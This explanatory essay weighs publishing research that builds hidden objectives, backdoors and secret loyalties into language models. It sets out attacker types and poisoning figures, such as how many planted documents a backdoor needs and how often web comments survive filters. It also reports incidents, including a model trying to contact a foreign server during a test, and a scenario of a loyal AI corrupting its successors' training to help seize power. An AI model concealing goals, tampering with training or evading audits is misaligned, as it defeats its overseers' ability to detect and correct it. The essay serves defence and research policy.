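# Publishing research that builds hidden objectives into AI models: misuse risks and benefits for auditing

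## Models built with hidden objectives and the decision to publish them

In AI safety research, a model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw so they can study it. The term comes from biology, where laboratories use fruit flies and mice as model organisms. In some AI model organisms, the flaw is a hidden objective, which is a goal the model acquired in training and does not reveal to its users or auditors. Auditors use these models to practise finding concealed goals and to learn which of their techniques work. But a paper about such a model usually also explains, in varying detail, how to train a concealed goal into a model, and a reader could use that explanation to do the same to a model that other people rely on. Researchers, reviewers and laboratories have to decide how much of this work to publish, and in what form.

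### How training shapes a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set by training; a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public internet. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the model acquires a broad command of language, facts and code, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. That comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The developer may give the model sample conversations to imitate. It may then use reinforcement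 learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate human judgements of quality and scores the first model's answers. Training then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some writers use "post-training" for everything that follows pretraining.

Companies do most of the pretraining of large models because it costs so much. The company chooses the training text but writes almost none of it. It also does the first round of fine-tuning, sometimes with examples and ratings from contractors. Who controls the model after that depends on whether the company publishes the weights. If it keeps them private, outsiders can only query the model or fine-tune it through a service that the company runs and can inspect. If it publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and fine-tune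 it without asking.

Making software this way complicates security, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity*. A programmer who sabotages ordinary software has to change its instructions, and a security tool can flag the change. A model instead learns its behaviour from patterns in data, so tampering with the data leaves no altered line of code. Banerjee and Aarne treat data poisoning (placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour) as the main route for attackers, in both pretraining and post-training. Learned behaviour also makes auditing harder, because an auditor cannot simply read a model's goals from its weights.

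### Hidden objectives, backdoors and secret loyalties

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also taught it about fictional errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. An auditor who asked the model for a sushi recipe might find chocolate in it and, after asking why, get a vague answer about depth of flavour. The model readily disclosed its objective until the researchers also trained it to conceal it. Having an objective and hiding it are separate properties, and an auditor can encounter either without the other.

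A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour, harmful or not, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label*, Li and Kim (2026) discuss protective uses, such as models that reveal privileged knowledge only to users who supply a credential. They want researchers to drop the flattering label and to treat such protections as insecure until rigorous tests support them.

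A secret loyalty is an intentionally installed and undisclosed disposition to advance one particular actor's interests. This definition follows Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, who call the favoured actor the principal. A harmless example would be a model that a baker has had fine-tuned to recommend the bakery, without saying why, whenever somebody asks where to eat. If the baker disclosed this on the shop's website, the loyalty would be overt and would fall outside the definition. A preference that nobody installed would also fall outside it. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of the paper, Kwon and colleagues recall that in July 2025 observers found Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that the behaviour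 was unintended and had emerged from what the model knew about its origins. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, though a user would have had trouble telling the difference.

The terms overlap. A secret loyalty is usually a hidden objective that serves a principal, whereas the chocolate model had a hidden objective but served nobody. A loyalty that appears only after a trigger is also a backdoor. It therefore helps to describe how a model behaves before deciding what to call it, and Kwon and colleagues offer two scales for this. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations that set off the behaviour, from a single password or signal to every interaction, which the model continuously assesses for a chance to help its principal. *Action-space breadth* is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one action that the attacker fixed in advance to whatever the model judges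 most useful at the time.

| Example | What sets the behaviour off | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Credential model (backdoor) | One credential | Opens a set body of knowledge |
| Chocolate model (hidden objective) | Any request where it expects a reward model to make a known error | Exploits the error, including some errors that it had no practice in exploiting |
| Bakery model (secret loyalty) | Any question about where to eat | Favours one shop, with arguments of its own choosing |

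A model can be narrow on one scale and broad on the other. A password might activate a model that from then on uses its own judgement, and a model with no trigger might only ever repeat one phrase. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, notes that existing research has explored only some of these combinations, and he worries most about models with the broadest activation or action. Kwon and colleagues say that early work shows narrow variants to be feasible, but they consider it an open question whether anyone can build the broad ones with current methods. A reviewer who sees "secret loyalty" in a title should therefore check where the model falls on both scales, since success with a narrow loyalty does not establish that the broad kind works.

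### Why researchers build them

If an auditor reports that a model has no hidden objective, the model may have none, or the auditor may have missed it. The report can't show which, and more audits of models with unknown goals wouldn't help. Anthropic says it trained in a hidden objective for this reason, because a known objective provides clear criteria for judging the auditors' answer. An unmodified copy of the same model serves as the control, since any hidden objective an auditor reports there is a false alarm.

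An alignment audit, a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives, needs this kind of calibration more than most tests do, because a model that deceives well will also evade the tests for deception. Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and colleagues (2023) made this difficulty central to *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the proposal that gave the field its name. They were concerned with models that come to deceive their developers as an accidental by-product of training, and they observed that nobody had strong empirical evidence about such models. They argued that research therefore has to begin with models that are deceptive by design. Scientists could use such models to study what causes the failure and which countermeasures catch it. If the risk was real, they could also use them to persuade other laboratories and governments of it.

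Hubinger and colleagues did not want every demonstration to count equally. They described degrees of realism:

1. The model can do the undesirable thing after explicit training or prompting.
2. The behaviour appears under special circumstances that make it likelier.
3. It appears in training much like a developer's normal training.
4. It appears even though the developer designed the training to discourage it.

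Explicitly training a model to hide a goal is a first step. It proves that a model can do this, but doesn't provide an estimate of how often the behaviour would arise by itself.

Researchers put the idea into practice fairly quickly. In 2024 a team led by Hubinger reported that hidden behaviours could persist through safety training. In March 2025 Anthropic described its blind auditing game, in which teams investigated the chocolate model without knowing its hidden objective. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger presented what they call the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues now ask for reproducible models across the whole range of both scales. Over these three years the subject widened from goals a model might acquire by accident to include those a person might deliberately install.

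That change matters for publication because it affects one of the standing objections to model organisms. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that a flaw researchers train into a model may work differently from one that emerges naturally, so lessons from the first may not apply to the second. This objection is much weaker for secret loyalties, because a real attacker would also install the goal deliberately, perhaps by similar means. The model organism is therefore closer to what auditors fear, but its training method is also closer to what an attacker would want.

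Hubinger and colleagues wrote little about that attacker in their 2023 proposal, and their list of objections does not include the risk that someone reads the method and uses it. The first objection is that the models themselves might do harm. They answered that the models of the day were too weak, that they planned only to fine-tune existing ones, and that the concrete risk stayed limited "so long as model organisms of misalignment are not released publicly". They did say that the concerns would be worth re-evaluating after some progress. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* now recommends that the community release model organisms as shared infrastructure, with standards for responsible disclosure. A group that follows this advice cannot rely on the 2023 argument for reassurance, because that argument assumed the models would not be released.

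### Dual use, and what an attack "requires"

Research is dual use when the same results can serve a legitimate purpose and a harmful one. That definition covers a great deal of science, so the label is informative only where the harm would be serious and little further work would be needed to cause it. When a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* remarked that the work seemed very dual use, one of its authors, speaking personally, agreed. The author thought that making a prototype was good and arguably necessary, but that explaining how to make one would be bad. One option was to build the models and report what studying them reveals, but not how they were made. The author did the work because defences should be mature before real attacks of this kind arrive, and artificial stress tests were the best way the author knew to achieve that.

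Whether leaving out the method helps depends on what an attacker lacks. Papers and reviews often say that an attack "requires training internals", meaning the weights, the training data, the reward signals and the controls of the training process. This can mean that the attacker needs *access* to these things, such as a copy of the weights or an account that can change a training run, or that the attacker needs to *know how they work*, including which kind of change produces which behaviour and how to tell whether the change has worked. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists attackers' capabilities and knowledge separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

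A paper mostly supplies knowledge. Even a detailed one cannot give an outsider access to a company's training cluster. For a closed model, the phrase "requires training internals" may therefore be reassuring if it refers to access. For an open-weight model it offers hardly any reassurance, because anyone can download the weights and know-how may be the only thing missing. An employee who already has access but has never done this kind of work may also lack only know-how. A release that includes trained weights provides some access as well as knowledge. An author who uses the phrase in a risk statement should say whether it means access or know-how, and which model it applies to.

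### A case to decide

To test auditing tools, a hypothetical university group fine-tunes an open-weight model to steer purchasing advice towards a supplier that does not exist. A user who asks which office chairs to order gets a sensible comparison in which this supplier comes out ahead more often than it should. If the user asks whether the model favours any supplier, the model denies it. On other subjects it behaves as before. The group now has the altered weights, the training examples, the code and a written account of its findings. It can publish all of these or none, or publish some and share others only with auditors it has vetted.

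The model sits somewhere in the middle of both scales. Activation is fairly wide, because any request for purchasing advice triggers the hidden objective without a password. The range of action is narrower, because the model always favours the same supplier, though it finds its own arguments. Strictly speaking, it has no principal, since a fictional company has no interests to advance, but repeating the work with a real company's name would create one. The case is deliberately mild, since a biased comparison of office chairs hurts nobody. The difficulty is mostly in what else the same method could do.

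The group's decision turns on these questions:

- Who would want a model that behaves like this, and which people would have to rely on it before any harm followed?
- What access would that person need? The group itself needed only public weights and the means to fine-tune them, but changing the model that a company serves to its customers is a different task.
- What is the marginal uplift, that is, what would the publication enable an attacker to do beyond what the attacker could have done without it? If earlier papers already describe the method, the answer may be very little.
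- What would auditors gain, and from which item? Somebody testing a detection tool needs a model to test it on and may have no use for the code that produced it.
- Which choices can the group reverse? It can publish a method next year that it withholds now. It cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.
- Who else has a say, whether through law, the original model's licence, the university, the funder or the conference?

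## Who could misuse the methods, and for what

A dishonest furniture supplier might want something like the university group's office-chair model, but most writing about this threat concerns people with larger aims. Banerjee and Aarne list the possible attackers in detail. They wrote with the US government in mind and considered only frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time). Their typical attacker is therefore an enemy of the United States who wants to corrupt a model used by US agencies, soldiers or programmers.

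### The candidate attackers

Banerjee and Aarne compare four kinds of attacker by motive, resources and what exposure would cost them:

| Attacker | Motive | Resources | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Military advantage, intelligence, sabotage of a rival | Large budgets, skilled teams, software flaws that nobody else knows about | Diplomatic damage, sanctions, retaliation |
| Company insiders | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign service; for executives, personal power | Legitimate access and inside knowledge, but only one person's means | Prosecution, civil claims |
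| Terrorist groups | A political cause, survival against military operations | Small budgets, limited skill | Military retaliation, prosecution |
| Misaligned AI systems | A goal that emerged by accident in training | Whatever the model's abilities and its place inside the company allow | Retraining, modification or shutdown |

They consider states the most likely attackers because states have the means and have run comparable operations before, such as the Triton malware attack on industrial control systems. But even a state has to choose its targets, because a secret software flaw loses its value once a victim discovers it. Hackers who use one against an AI company may not be able to use it on another target. A state can also recruit an employee, in which case the first two rows of the table describe the same attack.

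Banerjee and Aarne rate an attack by insiders as moderately likely. The threat of prosecution deters some insiders, although the authors know of no court that has decided whether US computer-fraud law covers an employee who corrupts a model through access the company granted. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence an internal inquiry. An executive faces the same penalties as an engineer, but far fewer people can expose an executive. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. Those cases show that company leaders sometimes deceive regulators and investors on a large scale, but they are weak evidence of how many leaders would want a secretly loyal model.

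On this assessment, terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. Their budgets and skills limit them to crude attempts at poisoning public data, which defenders can detect more easily. Banerjee and Aarne add that AI tools may partly make up for their lack of skill.

A misaligned AI system might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Companies already use models to write code and hope to automate AI research, so a model could have many opportunities to do this. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the ability but expect that to change soon.

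They leave criminals out because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. They do consider one financial scheme, in which an attacker biases a model towards certain securities and buys them before investors follow its advice. But the attacker could not predict how far investors would follow that advice, regulators watch for unusual trading, and simpler frauds exist.

That reasoning is persuasive for someone who has to break into a frontier company, but much less so for a business that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to its own customers as an impartial adviser. Such a business has nothing to break into, and it profits from every sale the model steers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* includes corporations among the possible principals. A reviewer who starts from the table above should add a row for them, since the office-chair model is closer to their needs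 than to an intelligence service's.

### What a corrupted model could do

The harms require different levels of ability from the model. Slanted answers require the least, because any model that can hold a conversation can favour one side. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about this harm, because evaluators can detect a constant political slant by repeatedly asking the model the same sensitive questions. People will still disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and the developer may struggle to remove a slant without making the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne's confidence also depends on evaluators knowing which subjects to ask about. Governments have reason to test a model on geopolitics, but a slant on a subject hardly anyone would test, such as office chairs, could go unnoticed.

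A model trained to write insecure code when a trigger appears can do harm only if programmers trust it with real work. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from large technology companies that AI generates 25 to 30 per cent of their new code, and they consider basic backdoors of this kind already technically feasible. In their fictional scenario, Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular coding agent in 2028. The agent's insecure code spreads into banks, defence contractors and government agencies, and when the developer finds out nine months later, nobody can separate the safe code from the rest. Such an attack would appeal to an attacker because it requires corrupting one model instead of thousands of separate programs. However, showing that a backdoor works in a laboratory does not establish that a spy could get one into a leading company's model unnoticed.

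Sustained covert work for a principal is much more demanding, because the model has to recognise when a situation matters to the principal, decide what would help, and keep its purpose hidden in settings the attacker didn't foresee. But the attacker might not need a new method. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the technique that gives today's model a simple bias could produce a capable schemer if applied to a stronger model. This is the most awkward point in their analysis for a group deciding whether to publish the office-chair method, because others could use the method on later models, while the group's own experiments can only show what it does to present ones.

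The most extreme misuse is to help a small group seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems take over enough of that work, a small group that controls the systems needs fewer people to cooperate. A secret loyalty would let the group gain that control while everyone else believed that the systems served the state or the company.

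Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes one route in more detail. Forethought is the research organisation that published the coup argument. The route runs as follows:

1. An AI company comes to rely on its models for nearly all of its AI research.
2. A secretly loyal model among them tampers with the development of later models, so that they share its loyalty.
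3. Every advanced system from that company then serves the same principal.
4. Those systems help the principal to take power.

The note's author thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, and calls the note rough and tentative. Each step depends on the one before it, so a company that reliably audits its models at step 2 would stop the sequence. None of this has happened, and the argument is best read as a reason to develop defences early.

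### What has happened so far

Writers on the subject often cite two incidents from 2025 as signs that the threat is real. In the first, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing text in public code repositories that the company used for training. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline*, a 2025 post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator on the website of the bug-bounty programme 0DIN. They found that R1 dropped its safety restrictions when a user referred to Pliny's work, even without an internet connection. They concluded that R1 had learned this from his public collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

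The explanation is plausible, since researchers have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents in controlled experiments. But Figueroa and Pliny inferred it from the model's answers. They did not examine the training data or compare R1 with a version trained without the collection, and they quote no response from DeepSeek. As confirmation, they offer a social-media post in which Figueroa himself called the case data poisoning. R1 might have responded the same way after training on ordinary discussion of Pliny elsewhere on the web. The collection also covered more than 25 models and had an obvious use apart from poisoning, so its presence in the training data would not prove that anyone put it online to corrupt R1. Even if the account is right in every detail, R1 misbehaved when a user asked it to, without having a hidden goal of its own or serving a principal.

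The evidence about Grok 4 is much better. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing the behaviour at the first attempt with a paid account. He asked which side the model supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". The Decoder reported similar searches after questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. But the behaviour varied. Another user saw Grok 4 look for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine", and when Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison of the arguments.

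Willison also asked Grok for its system prompt, the written instructions a company places before each conversation, and found no mention of Musk there. His best guess was that Grok turned to Musk because it could identify him as the owner of xAI, the company that made it. xAI gave a matching explanation four days later. It changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and Willison recorded the published change.

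Musk had an obvious interest in the behaviour, but that alone is weak evidence that somebody installed it. Anyone who opened the model's reasoning could see the searches, and a small change of wording could stop them. A deliberate and competent attacker would have wanted the searches hidden and the behaviour to survive rewording. Still, the account of the cause comes from xAI and an outsider's guess, and neither lets other people check how the company trained the model. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who complained that Grok 4 was already showing concerning behaviour that xAI had not documented.

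A newer case involves Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads as part of a security test. The model ruled out using external tools in its written reasoning, but then tried to send a short test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, there might be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million weekly actions. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training, and Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

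Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its models to governments as a "sovereign" alternative, so it had a commercial interest in the story. The political climate also favoured suspicion, since the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products a week earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Outside researchers offered a more mundane explanation, that Qwen could have learned the behaviour from Alibaba's training exercises if these routinely saved files to the company's own servers.

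Critics also objected that Cohere, when looking for the cause, gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it finish, which makes the model likely to supply an address. Cohere answered that the original attempt had come without this prompting, and it published its raw logs with a script for repeating the test. One sceptic who studied the logs, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, accepted that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but found nothing to confirm a backdoor or intentional concealment. Outsiders can use the logs to check what the model did, but not why it did so, because that depends on how Alibaba trained it.

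An insider has also reportedly interfered with training, though apparently not to give a model a goal. In October 2024, messages circulated in China alleging that an intern at ByteDance had sabotaged the company's model training for two months. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance gets Suxtnet'd, Taiwan Healthcare and Internet Democracy* relays claims that his code reached more than 8,000 chips and that he altered colleagues' model weights so that their results could not be reproduced. People who said they had worked with him attributed this to a struggle over computing resources. ByteDance fired him but denied any effect on the reliability of its main model, and the size of the damage remains disputed. If the core of the story is true, a junior employee with an ordinary workplace motive interfered with training for weeks, and someone with a subtler aim might have attracted less attention.

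None of these cases involves a confirmed hidden objective that an attacker installed in a deployed model. A well-made one might never become public, so the lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that none exists.

### Are current models capable of a broad loyalty?

Banerjee and Aarne hold that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Situational awareness here means a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and agency means its ability to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. If they were right, attackers could not yet cause the worst harms, and publishing research on narrow loyalties would be less risky.

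The part about agency looks doubtful by late 2026. Researchers at Microsoft reported that a small edit to a model's weights can install a backdoor, and said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had "discovered most of this threat autonomously". ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* identifies the model behind the agent as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had already superseded. The claim is Microsoft's own, and doing research on request is easier than doing it secretly against the wishes of the people watching. The claim still suggests that models can carry out long technical tasks with little guidance.

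If xAI's explanation is correct, Grok 4 had earlier shown modest situational awareness by working out whose opinion might matter. A broad loyalty would also need a settled aim and the ability to conceal it, but Grok 4 made no attempt at concealment.

Most evidence on concealment comes from narrow loyalties. In January 2026 Forethought guessed that black-box audits, in which auditors can only query the model, could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time. By May, Lamerton and Roger had built narrowly loyal models that black-box auditors could not tell from ordinary ones. This result weakens Forethought's guess but does not refute it for broad loyalties. A model that acts for its principal only in rare conditions gives auditors little to find, but one that looks for opportunities everywhere should reveal its loyalty more often, unless it is very good at judging when to hold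 back.

One contributor to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* thinks that developers can, at least in the near term, give an AI agent a specific loyalty, but the experiment cited in support is again the narrow one. Few people appear to have tried to build a broad loyalty, so the lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence that it cannot be done. An author writing a risk statement in late 2026 could defensibly say that broad loyalties have not been demonstrated. The claim that models lack the necessary awareness and agency would need fresh tests on current models, and it could be out of date before the paper appears.

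### Easier ways to the same end

Sceptics may still doubt that anyone would use these methods, because the owner of a chatbot can change its answers by editing a few lines of text. xAI needed no hidden training in July 2025 when it told Grok in its system prompt to assume that some information from the media was biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users soon complained of a political slant.

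Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies do not reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has never been audited. For an insider, swapping in a model prepared elsewhere could be much easier than corrupting the official one through its training data. Outsiders who poison public data cannot control whether their text survives the company's filters or affects the model as they intended. A spy agency that wants one company's secrets may do better to break into that company.

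The absence of known attacks fits this view. Microsoft has not seen anyone use its weight-editing technique outside the laboratory. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro that talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", though he agreed that the research is a reason to prepare.

The easier methods have drawbacks for an attacker who needs secrecy. People can sometimes read a system prompt, as Willison did with Grok's, and an ordinary break-in gives access to one victim at a time. A hidden objective is part of the weights and is copied along with them. Swapping models also saves less work than it seems to, because the insider still has to produce a loyal model. A prompt may be enough for that, but an insider who wants the loyalty in the weights would find a published training method useful, even without poisoning any data.

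The office-chair supplier faces the same choice on a small scale. If it runs its own shopping assistant, it can state the preference in one line of the system prompt and doesn't need the university group's method. The method becomes useful if the supplier wants other shops to download and run the model themselves, because those shops could read a system prompt but could not read the preference from the weights.

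## What can be done without access to a model's weights

A furniture seller who wants a popular chatbot to recommend its chairs will usually have neither the chatbot's weights nor internal access at the company that trains it. The seller can still put text on the public web and hope that the company trains on it. If the company sells fine-tuning, the seller can also upload examples and get back an altered version of the model. Planted web text could affect everyone who uses the chatbot, but the seller has very little control over how. Fine-tuning gives the seller far more control, but only over its own version, which other people will use only if the seller provides it to them.

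### Getting text into the training data

Companies gather much of their pretraining text with crawlers, programs that copy public web pages in bulk. An outsider can choose what the planted text says and where to post it, but cannot see which pages the crawler copies, which of them the company's filters discard, what else the training data contains, or what further training the model gets. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

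Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that the route was practical all the same. They pointed to expired web addresses that published datasets still relied on, which an attacker could buy, and to Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one large open dataset, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked instead at the comment sections of ordinary web pages and estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in training data. They multiplied three figures:

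- the share of sampled pages that had a comment section (3.4 per cent);
- the share of planted comments that remained once software had reduced the page to plain text (71.9 per cent);
- the share of those that passed the filters for language and quality (5.5 per cent).

The product is about 0.13 per cent, or roughly one attempt in 750. This is a rough estimate because Graf and colleagues edited saved copies of pages instead of posting on live sites, so it leaves out some of the spam protection a real attacker would meet. It also relies on one openly published set of filters, and a company's own may be stricter or looser.

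### How many documents an attack needs

How useful odds of one in 750 are to an attacker depends on how many documents have to get through. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured that number for a very simple backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). In the main runs, each model read about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so larger models also read more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

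The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 tokens in total. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data, or about one token in 620,000.

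Earlier studies described the amount of text an attacker must plant as a percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1 per cent. On that view, large models are safer because the attacker has to plant more text as the training set grows. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same, while a larger training set offers more places to plant them and makes them harder to find. The table compares the two views for documents of the same average length.

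| Size of training set | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed to reach 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the case in the last row of the table. Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, by further training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended on the number of planted examples the model had seen and hardly on their share of the training data. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone.

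If each attempt has a one in 750 chance of success, getting 250 documents into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting could achieve. This estimate is probably too low, because their planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 pages with one such comment each would contain much less planted text than the 250 documents did.

### What survives later training

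Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because it is easy to measure in a freshly pretrained model. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, or whether the same number of documents would install anything more harmful.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed an attack from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which planted documents made up at most 0.1 per cent. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to operate a computer by typing commands. They counted the attack as successful if, when a trigger was present, the agent issued a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

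The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests with one kind of trigger, and for 10.5 per cent with another. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so such tests would not have revealed the problem. Larger models were easier to attack. With the more effective trigger, success rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the next and 92.7 per cent in the largest. The attack would succeed less often with a single try, but an attacker whose trigger reaches many users gets many tries.

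These results took far more than 250 documents, because 0.1 per cent of the data in this experiment was about half a million documents. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, placing that many would take about 385 million attempts. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the less effective trigger still worked, but on only 1.4 per cent of requests and in a single training run. They did not test whether this behaviour depends on the number of documents or on their share of the data. An attacker who wants something more useful than gibberish would probably need many more documents.

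Graf and colleagues tested a preference for one company over its rival that needed no trigger, which is closer to the office-chair model. After pretraining on data containing 0.1 per cent planted text, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the chosen company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning then reduced this 19-point gap to 2.6 points. The larger models kept less of the preference than the smaller ones.

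The backdoor grew stronger with model size, while the preference faded. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples weaken a general preference but leave a backdoor intact because they never contain its trigger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, including their measures of success and fine-tuning methods.

### What the developer can check

Graf and colleagues suggest that, before training, developers prefer sources they know, filter user comments separately from the rest of a page, and compare older and newer copies of a page to see what visitors have added. But if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough for a simple backdoor, filters would have to catch nearly every one.

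Hu and colleagues have more confidence in monitoring an agent's actions. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and the developer can block risky commands or ask a person to confirm them. This works well for commands but poorly for advice. Nobody can stop a biased chair recommendation when it appears, because on its own it looks like a reasonable opinion.

### Why the 2025 team published

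Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their result might encourage attackers. They published it anyway, mainly because they argued that a warning helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the planted text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Their other reasons were that they had not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training and that other researchers had already described attacks of this kind. They released neither code nor data.

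In its announcement of the study, Anthropic added that the attackers' main problem had always been getting any text into a training set, not the exact number of documents. It pointed out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer.

Some of this reasoning quickly became outdated. Hu and colleagues have demonstrated an attack that survives post-training, though only in small models, and they published their code. Graf and colleagues have quantified the difficulty that Anthropic relied on, and it does not look prohibitive for a simple backdoor. The argument about who moves first remains stronger, but it applies only if the developer inspects its data and can recognise a planted document. When authors justify publication by saying that something has not yet been demonstrated, reviewers should ask how long that is likely to remain true.

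### Fine-tuning through a developer's service

A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the training examples and perhaps a few settings. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer may know little about the training procedure. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI gives no details of how its service fine-tunes a model. But the customer can question the finished model, change the examples and try again, while someone who plants text on the web must wait months for the developer to release a model before doing the same.

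Souly and colleagues also took this route, using OpenAI's public service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. As in pretraining, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. On an open-weight model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. OpenAI's service accepted such data at the time, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the company's safeguards, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a service would let through in late 2026.

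The developer is in a much stronger position here than with web data. It holds the uploaded examples and the altered weights, and it runs the model for the customer, so it can screen the data, audit the model before anyone uses it, and withdraw it later. But it may be unable to judge the customer's purpose. A shop has a good reason to want an assistant that recommends its own chairs, and the training examples may not show whether the shop will tell its customers about the preference.

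The customer also controls only its own version of the model. It cannot give the weights to other shops to run, and its examples do not change the model the developer serves to everyone else. One partial exception is that some companies train later models on users' conversations and ratings. Banerjee and Aarne warn that outsiders could try to influence a model through this feedback.

### Traits that pass through innocuous-looking data

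Screening uploaded examples works best if examples that teach bad behaviour look bad. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues cast doubt on whether they do, with a finding they called subliminal learning. They told one model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the remaining lists of numbers. The second model then named cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

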